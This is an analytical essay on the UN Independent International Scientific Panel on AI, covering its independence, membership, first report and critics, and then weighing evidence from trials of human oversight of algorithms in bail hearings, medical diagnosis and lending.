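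The resolution has no clause on who approves a report. In its comments on an early draft, ICC (2025), a business organisation, quoted a provision for an Expert Committee that would "oversee all outputs" and have two chairs appointed by the Secretary-General. The final text has no such committee, and the panel's members elect their own co-chairs. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

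In practice, the members approved their own report. They state in it that they "exercised full discretion" over its contents, and governments received it on the morning of publication. Governments can still influence which subjects the Panel studies, because the Panel has promised to take account of the Global Dialogue and to accept new tasks from member states. This division of labour seems reasonable as long as the members can also study subjects nobody has requested, which the resolution allows.

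How the members settle disagreements is less clear. Oweke explained that governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own rules. On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for that information.

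### "Fully independent"

Guterres called the Panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" on AI when he announced its members' names in February, CTV News reported. He repeated the claim in July. At the Panel's first meeting in March, he told members they would be independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

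The claim of independence is strongest with regard to governments. No government approves the text, and each member has formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from one. However, some members advise their governments or chair official bodies. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The promise does not remove the loyalties that come with such a post, but people with no experience of government might write a report that is less useful to officials.

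The case is weaker for companies. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Oweke doubted that the Panel could stay free of the industry's influence with four of its 40 members in such jobs. Others have founded businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. Excluding all of them would deprive the Panel of knowledge about companies' systems that academics do not have, and the four company employees cannot outvote the other 36 members. The main problem is that outsiders cannot check whether, for example, Barral took part in writing about Google's models. A published rule on when members must step aside would solve much of this problem.

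The money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The preliminary report thanks these donors for financial and in-kind help but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues complained about this omission, though they added that it is not evidence of capture. They recommended pooling the contributions so that nobody could link a particular country's money to a particular finding. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it has also received Omidyar money.

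In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A donor's investment in a company is a good reason to check what the Panel wrote about that company, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding. Still, the report undercut the word "fully", which Guterres had used without qualification less than three months earlier.

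The panel is also not fully independent of the UN. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads that office, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office also worked on the report. Tucker and colleagues wanted the scientific work clearly separated from a secretariat with its own policy aims.

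The Panel's writing is already partly separated from the UN, because its three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on substance and to the university only for administration. Still, a few passages suit the UN. The Panel called a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, noted the Panel's support for a UN-backed global AI fund, which Guterres had been promoting since before the Panel first met. The members may well have reached these views on their own, but outsiders cannot tell without records of their discussions.

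### "Globally diverse" and "multidisciplinary"

By nationality, the Panel is as diverse as Guterres claimed. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members come from African countries.

The members' workplaces are less varied than their nationalities. Six members have their main jobs at American universities and four at American companies, although only two of the ten are listed as American. Ressa also teaches at Columbia University in New York. Of the eight Africans, four work at universities in Europe or North America. The resolution limits how many members can share a nationality or an employer but not how many can work for employers from one country.

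This matters more for the Panel's evidence than for its members' judgement. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know what a ministry in Dakar needs, but the Panel can only assess existing research, much of which concerns rich countries and the English language, as Ravindran's complaint about stories "from the west" suggested. A diverse group can notice and report this gap, as the Panel did about languages, but closing it requires funding for studies in places like Dakar.

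Of the three descriptions, "multidisciplinary" fits the Panel least well. About three quarters of the members are computer scientists or AI researchers. The rest include Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, two physicists, a former physician and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online. The published biographies identify only one economist, Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's investment fund GIC, even though the economy is one of the seven fields the Panel covers. None of the biographies mentions training in law or biosecurity.

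Many AI researchers now work on social questions, so counting job titles understates the group's range of expertise. The members can also consult outside experts informally, and they will probably need to, since they are considering briefs on legal systems and financial markets.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The IPCC is an obvious model for the shared facts Guterres hopes for. Governments help choose the questions it examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Hundreds of scientists contribute to each assessment, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The Scientific Panel has 40 members and finished its first report about three months after its first meeting.

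Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which lets any country with something to lose press for weaker wording. Tucker and colleagues called this the climate panel's sharpest independence problem, and Oweke noted that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But approval also commits governments, because a minister cannot easily dismiss a finding that the country's own delegation has accepted. No government approved any of the AI report's text, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not represent any government's official view.

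In 2025, negotiators argued over how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its administration and play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries mostly won. As a result, the Panel can write freely, but no government has promised to accept its findings, which is awkward for a plan that depends on shared facts.

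Speed matters most for findings about what AI systems can do, because on a six-year cycle, officials in 2026 would be reading about the models of 2020. Line-by-line approval would make more sense for subjects such as schooling or wages, where the evidence takes years to gather anyway and governments are more likely to contest it.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

Governments already had another scientific assessment of AI when the Panel began. The British government announced the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

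Governments have a modest formal role in the *International AI Safety Report*. Representatives from the 30 countries that Britain invited to the 2023 summit, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, advise the chair on its content, according to the British government's list of advisers. The UN Panel has no such advisers, but it has a mandate from the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote. The Panel also has a wider subject than the safety report, which concentrates on the safety of advanced AI. It covers benefits as well as risks, including AI in farming, health care and education.

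The two documents overlap a good deal. The Panel cites the safety report several times, including as its source for the evidence dilemma, one of its main conclusions, so readers should not treat agreement between the two as separate confirmation. Bengio's role as chair of both makes them even less independent. His experience probably helped 40 people who had barely met to finish on time, but a government that distrusts his view of AI risk will not find a second opinion in the Panel's report.

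### Whether the first report met its purpose

The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting, as Guterres had promised. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. He described the report as a "downpayment" on the Panel's commitment to provide an authoritative reference point, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

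The Panel's findings are preliminary, as the report's title says. The members reported a "broad consensus" but did not expect anyone to endorse every point. They also listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and what it will do to jobs. The Panel found over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but little evidence about which ones work. That lack of evidence is especially important for Guterres's argument because he expected better facts to lead to "smarter" guardrails.

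The report gave governments a common starting point for discussion, which is the more modest part of what Guterres promised. It collected findings about AI's abilities, benefits and harms in one place, and every government could read them before Geneva. It did not supply common methods of measurement, and the Panel considers existing methods underdeveloped. A smaller obstacle is that the Panel's website offers the full text only in English and French, though the summary is available in all six official UN languages.

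The co-chairs left out policy recommendations to keep the work from becoming political, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They had little choice, because the resolution bans prescriptive reports.

### Praise and criticism

Fudan University gave one of the warmest assessments, praising the report for replacing a "competition of opinions" with common evidence and for treating developing countries as participants in AI governance, not just recipients of technology. The review also highlighted the Panel's two Chinese members and the report's favourable remarks about Chinese open models. National pride may explain some of the enthusiasm, but praise from a leading Chinese university is useful to a body that needs the trust of rival powers. But the review also observed that developed countries and a few foundations still provide most of the money for many projects of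 this kind, and argued that donors should bring shared capacity, transparency and shared ownership as well as their own agendas.

The criticism from Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, is harder to dismiss because they want the Panel to succeed. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed it. They argued that the Panel's task is to record disagreement as well as consensus, and that the report plays down the disagreement. This is only partly fair. The report shows that economists' forecasts diverge widely and includes conflicting findings on jobs, but it does not show disagreement among the Panel's own 40 members. If six of them rejected the warning about catastrophic outcomes, a government would want to know but could not find out from the report.

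They also accused the Panel of inconsistency for warning that developers run most tests of their own systems while relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The Panel's reference list does include Anthropic's reports on its own model. The charge is weaker for the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, which comes from the non-profit METR. The Panel could hardly avoid company data in 2026, but it could have marked which findings depend on that data.

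Critics disagreed about the report's emphasis. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They suspected that these priorities reflected prominent members' research interests. McNeil saw a different bias, towards spreading AI as widely as possible. He credited the Panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few companies more directly than earlier UN documents had. But a country that builds its own data centres may still depend on American chips, cloud services and models, so rapid adoption could strengthen the same companies.

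The Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" also drew an objection. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may copy the omission into their policies. As he acknowledged, the Panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions" in a bullet point on page 38, so its members plainly know that people are responsible. A court can hold a car manufacturer liable even if the definition of a car doesn't mention manufacturers. But lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition than a bullet point later in the report, and the Panel could easily have added a clause about developers.

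## "Science informs, but humans decide": separating facts from choices

Guterres wanted the Scientific Panel to supply facts and governments to choose what to do with them. His phrase for this in New Delhi, "Science informs, but humans decide", also covers individual decisions, in which a machine makes a recommendation about one patient or one defendant and a person chooses. He moved from policy to individual decisions within three sentences and gave no argument for the step.

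In Geneva in July, Guterres kept only the claim about individual decisions. He said that in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer". He replaced "science" with "machines" and added "must", which turned a description into a rule, and he listed that rule among his "red lines". He also added that whoever decides has to answer for the result. Policing replaced credit among his examples, and he did not explain why.

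The two claims can conflict. Suppose a parliament studies the evidence and votes to let software read eye scans without a doctor checking each one. Humans would have set the policy, but no human would decide each patient's case. Guterres called his rule a red line, implying that a parliament should not have that option.

### Why facts do not settle the matter

The argument for the policy claim is familiar, though Guterres did not spell it out. Facts can show how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on values, such as how much weight a society gives to safety, cost or fairness. The people with the authority to choose between values should therefore decide, and scientific expertise does not give anyone that authority. An eye surgeon, for example, knows more than a minister about blindness but has no better claim to decide how much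 of the national budget should go to preventing it.

Stricter limits on a medical AI tool's errors can delay its benefits. In a hypothetical district, 5,000 people a year have a diabetic eye disease that needs treatment, and doctors find 2,000 of them. An AI tool that is ready now would find 4,500, or 90 per cent. The regulator could approve it, or require another year of work that would raise the figure to 4,750, or 95 per cent.

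Waiting would leave 2,500 more patients undiagnosed in the first year and lead to 250 more diagnoses in each year after that, so it would take ten years to make up for the delay. But approving the tool now could leave some patients worse off. Suppose it replaces the doctors' examinations and misses one patient in ten in every group. It then finds 2,700 of the 3,000 patients whom nobody finds today, but misses 200 of the 2,000 whom doctors would have found. Two people who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about what to do, because one wants as few people as possible to go blind and will approve the tool at once, while the other thinks a health service must not take away care that works and will hold out for a stricter limit.

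Published error rates don't settle the same question either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited an AI health assistant that was right 93 per cent of the time in a first assessment of patients, against 85 per cent for a comparable foreign product. It is more accurate, but whether seven errors in a hundred are tolerable depends on whether they send healthy people to hospital, which wastes a day, or sick people home, which can be fatal.

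Guterres made a choice of this kind himself in Geneva. He said that no medicine reaches a child "until it is proven safe", and asked companies to meet a similar standard for any AI system that children can use. In the same speech he praised AI tutors and regretted that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most. A strict test for children will also delay some good tutors. Accepting that delay is reasonable, but it is a choice that scientific evidence cannot settle.

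### Values inside the science

This argument assumes that scientists can finish their part of the work before anyone brings in values. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner noted that we want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, even calling a drug "proven safe" involves a value judgement about how much proof is enough.

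Scientists might avoid the problem by reporting only a probability and leaving others to decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 per cent. This reply is hasty, because a scientist can give a range without thinking about poison or buckles. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agreed with critics of Rudner's argument but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

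The Panel's warning about possible catastrophe, for example, came without a probability, so the chance could be one in three or one in ten thousand. By including the warning in their summary, the members judged that the risk deserved a minister's attention. According to Digital Watch, Bengio had explained this reasoning in New Delhi, saying that policymakers should pay attention to clues of a potentially catastrophic risk even without proof. This is sensible advice, but it makes the standard of evidence depend on how serious a mistake would be, as Rudner described.

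Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that values enter well before the conclusion, when researchers choose a method, sort their data and interpret the results. At each stage they can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and with a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different results each time. The paper industry had requested the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists disagreed so much that they voted and called four votes a consensus. Maine then relaxed its rules. Pathologists who treat every doubtful spot as harmless may expose the public to more dioxin, but treating them all as cancer could impose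 needless costs on industry. Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Countries that assumed there was one set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

Another philosopher, Ernan McMullin, had argued that the people who use the science should weigh the consequences. Douglas replied that those people cannot weigh choices they never see. A minister, for example, receives a tumour count without seeing which slides were hard to classify.

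Measurements of AI involve similar choices. METR bases its time horizons on a 50 per cent success rate, but it could have chosen another. At 99 per cent, the tasks would be much shorter. Someone worried about hackers, who can try again after a failure, might care about tasks that agents complete only one time in ten. All three figures would be accurate, but they would give readers very different impressions of how capable AI agents are.

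Some scholars still defend the older ideal. Brian MacGillivray argued in 2019 that risk assessment can be free of values. Hicks, Magnus and Wright replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that formal methods cannot resolve some of the trade-offs in research. Douglas, however, thought that values help decide how much evidence to demand but cannot replace it, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

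In March, Guterres told the Panel that the world needs an understanding of AI "grounded not in ideology, but in science", according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity* (2026). Even a scientist with no ideology has to decide whether to count the doubtful slides. The best remedy is for scientists to disclose such judgements, as Rudner recommended, and to give more than one result where they can. If the pathologists had reported tumour counts both with and without the doubtful cases, regulators could have decided themselves how cautious to be.

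### Narrowing and widening the options

Advisers also influence decisions through the options they present. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke's summary of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), describes four roles for experts. In his comparison, retold in American Scientist, a visitor asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" explains what a healthy diet contains, a "science arbiter" answers whatever the visitor asks, an "issue advocate" recommends a favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" provides information on all the restaurants. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their own preference as if it followed from the science.

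In the eye disease example, an adviser who tells the minister to choose between approving the tool and waiting has left out a third option, approving it only for patients doctors do not reach. That would find 4,700 of the 5,000 cases, almost as many as the better tool would find a year later, and nobody would lose an examination that works. But no adviser can list every option, and choosing which ones to list is another judgement. Pielke therefore thinks committees do this better than individuals, which is a point in favour of a 40-member panel.

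The Panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", wording close to that of its mandate. Its members can explain what a guardrail does and the evidence for it, but they should not tell governments to adopt it. The UN General Assembly gave the discussion of governance to the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. This division of roles is a fair answer to the worry about advisers who narrow the options, but it does not answer Rudner and Douglas, because a report with no recommendations can still depend on many judgements about doubtful evidence.

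The Panel's preliminary report blurs the line between informing and deciding in several places. The Panel wrote that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also called for regulating the systems that persuade and manipulate people, not just the content they produce, and called this the "most urgent governance shift required".

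A reader can test such statements by adding the missing goal as an "if" clause. Researchers can check the claim "If a government wants safer chatbots, it will need legal incentives", although the Panel found little evidence about which governance instruments work. "Most urgent" is harder to turn into a checkable claim, because it ranks one problem above others that a government might reasonably put first. Scientists don't need to spell out a goal as widely shared as preventing children's deaths. Leaving out the goal matters more on subjects such as political persuasion, where governments want different things.

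The IPCC works under the same formula, and Pielke accused it of "stealth issue advocacy", according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Unlike the IPCC, Guterres can advocate openly because he is a political official. When he launched the preliminary report, he told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). But he followed this with "The science is here", which made his advice sound like a finding.

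### Which humans decide

"Humans" could mean governments, officials, companies or the people affected. The line would still be true if five chief executives decided everything, an outcome Guterres had rejected in his opening address the day before. But he did not say how to divide the decisions among everyone else.

Companies now make many of these choices. The Panel reported that 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that many decisions about safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". Leading developers also decide for themselves how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and nobody outside verifies those limits. In spring 2026, developers withheld models that were unusually good at finding software flaws from the general public and gave selected organisations access. That was probably wise, but it also meant that private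 companies chose who could start repairing their software first. Developers know their models best and can act within days, which is a good reason to let them hold a model back in an emergency, but not to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

Governments have a better claim to decide, because they can make rules for everyone and, in democracies, voters can remove them. Guterres works for 193 governments, many of them unelected, and did not require that they be democratic. But in Geneva he called human rights "not negotiable". By that standard, even a government with full authority could not approve a system that entrenches discrimination.

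Many governments also lack the means to decide. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and, according to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff they need. A health ministry that buys a foreign diagnostic tool may accept the developer's trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without realizing it was a choice.

In practice, parliaments leave such details to regulators, who are unelected and often scientists. The same official may then both assess the evidence and decide what risk is acceptable. This can work if the law states the aim and the regulator publishes its reasons, but it does not separate the two roles as clearly as Guterres did.

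The people affected can tell officials things they would otherwise miss. In New Delhi, Swaminathan asked the Panel to make sure low-income women and farmers in remote places are heard, because they will use AI differently from people in rich countries. Patients can also accept a risk for themselves. But consent works only when the risk falls on the person who gives it, so no user can agree on behalf of strangers to the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

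### From policy to individual decisions

The argument about values supports human decisions much better in some individual cases than in others. It fits sentencing, because a judge has to weigh punishment against mercy each time. Reading an eye scan is mostly a factual matter once a regulator has decided which errors are tolerable, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor might be the better reader. Choosing the treatment depends more on values, since a patient may prefer poor sight to an operation. A lender makes its main value judgement when it decides how much risk to accept from all its customers, and assessing each application is then largely prediction.

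A machine meant only to "inform" can also make part of the decision, as the pathologists did. A doctor who reads "no disease found" does not see how close the scan came to the tool's threshold, or who set that threshold. Experiments are needed to find out whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes in practice.

The phrase "every high-stakes decision" therefore covers more than the argument about values can justify. In July, Guterres added the words "and answer", which suggests another reason for involving a person. A court can question a doctor about a diagnosis, but it cannot question a machine in the same way. This reason applies to eye scans as well as prison sentences. But it does not show that a doctor must check every scan, because the law could make the hospital or the manufacturer answer for the machine's mistakes.

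## Human oversight in courts, clinics and lending

In New Delhi, Guterres asked for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision" and named justice, healthcare and credit. Researchers have tested human oversight in randomised trials in all three fields. The human reviewers sometimes corrected the machine, but they also accepted some of its mistakes and overturned some of its correct decisions.

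### What makes oversight meaningful

Guterres did not define "meaningful". The most natural reading is that the reviewer must have a fair chance of changing the outcome for the better. That requires the authority to reject the machine's proposal, enough time to examine the case, information about the case and the reasons for the proposal, and the competence to judge both. It also requires a real chance of noticing an error, which depends on the task as much as on the person. A radiologist can recheck a spot that software has circled on a scan, but a doctor who reads a fluent paragraph ending in a diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning to find a flaw.

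Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A loan officer may have the formal right to overrule a score but expect trouble from a manager for doing so. An experienced judge with two minutes for each case may have time to read little more than the score.

People can also oversee a system at different moments. They can approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a judge sees a risk score and then sets bail. They can monitor a system that acts by itself and step in if necessary, for example by suspending a lending program when refusals suddenly jump. They can also audit a large batch of finished decisions for mistakes and patterns.

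Human approval of each decision can protect an individual from harm, but some faults are visible only across many cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

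Another audit examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm overlooked many Black patients. A doctor reviewing a single file would not have noticed this bias.

Guterres's February wording allows all these kinds of oversight. In Geneva in July, he said that humans "must decide", which requires human approval before each decision. This later rule is stricter but not clearly safer.

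### Early doubts about human reviewers

Public bodies have often defended controversial algorithms by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Ben Green collected examples in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). One came from Allegheny County in the United States, which uses software to help screen calls about suspected child neglect. The county said its supervisors had "full discretion" over these calls, and that it expected the software to have few harmful effects partly because its workers were willing to use their own judgement.

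Green argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight such policies assign them, so the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that a tool is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before it uses either. Guterres's formula, by contrast, rests on the assumption that adding a person is an improvement.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested that assumption by pooling the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as judges and lenders do. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments covered many unrelated tasks,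 so the average is a poor guide to any particular court or hospital, but several newer studies looked at real decisions or at practising professionals.

### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combined the scores with local policy into a recommendation of signature or cash.

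It is hard to measure how often judges are wrong about bail, because when a judge demands cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signature. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and random assignment solves part of it.

An error here means either a signature release followed by a crime or a cash demand on someone who would have behaved well. Nobody can count the unnecessary cash demands directly, but their number equals all the people in the group who would behave well minus those of them whom the judge released on a signature. Since chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, the groups with and without one should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. That unknown share cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can tell whether the recommendations made the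 judge more accurate without knowing how accurate the judge was.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24 per cent when the judge had, so the advice had some influence. But the error rate did not change. The judge demanded cash in about a quarter of cases either way, while following the formula would have meant demanding it in more than a third.

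The formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to require cash bail from people who would have committed no crime. A large language model's decisions were also less accurate than the judge's.

This result supports Guterres's case for human control, because a judge with real authority protected defendants from a tool that was too harsh. But the judge was just as accurate without the tool, so a court could have done as well without buying it. The results also come from one county and a simple formula, and a more accurate system might change the comparison.

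An average can also hide changes in who benefits. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but some signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the tool rated risky. The researchers called this evidence only suggestive.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It also found large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and why their responses differ. A small effect is reassuring to people who fear that judges simply follow AI advice, but disappointing to those who expected AI to make judges more consistent.

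### Doctors and automation bias

In medicine, AI has helped most where it points to something a doctor can check. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Sánchez reports, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two readers examine each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so there was no sign that the lighter workload had caused radiologists to miss more dangerous tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

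The amount of human effort a system involves is a bad measure of its safety. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease works without a specialist checking its results. In a trial with 900 people, it identified 87 per cent of those who had the disease and cleared 91 per cent of those who did not. If a diagnosis is a high-stakes decision, Guterres's July rule would forbid this system, even in places with no eye specialist.

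When doctors do check a machine's output, the main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept that output when they should question it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experts are vulnerable to automation bias but not how often it misleads them at work, because real products are wrong far less often and no patient's health depended on the answers.

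A missing warning can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The test set was designed to include many such misses, but the result shows that human reviewers who look mainly at what the software flags can miss what it leaves out.

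Training may not be enough to prevent this. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the original advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent with the original advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The study had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

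A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by hiding the AI's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the AI produced suggestions in all of them. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of cases with the suggestions visible and in 39 per cent with them hidden.

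The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 56 per cent, although it was not statistically significant. The assistant also helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of cases with it and 62 per cent without it. However, the doctors without AI could not use any other reference, so the comparison favours the AI more than one with ordinary practice would. The authors' listed affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

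There is some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation, and did barely better than chance. This suggests the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that they reasoned independently, because a doctor who accepts a conventional diagnosis from a chatbot may write the same note as one who worked it out alone.

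Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases and those who could not scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial used only six written cases and may not reflect hospital practice, but the result matches the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found. Sánchez suggests that doctors can easily check a marked spot on an image but cannot tell when to trust a complete diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the good results in breast screening and the poor ones in this trial.

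### Whether doctors lose their skills

A competent reviewer may become less competent by relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, which compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

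Other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients differed, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also noted that the doctors found advanced growths at almost the same rate before and after.

A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI. After it was removed, they kept no significant gain but did not fall below their starting level.

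The Norwegian trial is better evidence about skill because it followed the same doctors according to a plan. Unlike the Norwegian trial, however, the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the two results could both be right if doctors who get used to AI start to overlook only the smallest growths. Several inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also did few examinations in its final phase. For now, loss of skill is a reason for hospitals to test their doctors without AI from time to time, as Sánchez proposes, but not to withhold the software.

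### Loan officers who can overrule the score

Algorithms compare more favourably with people in lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic decisions on car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

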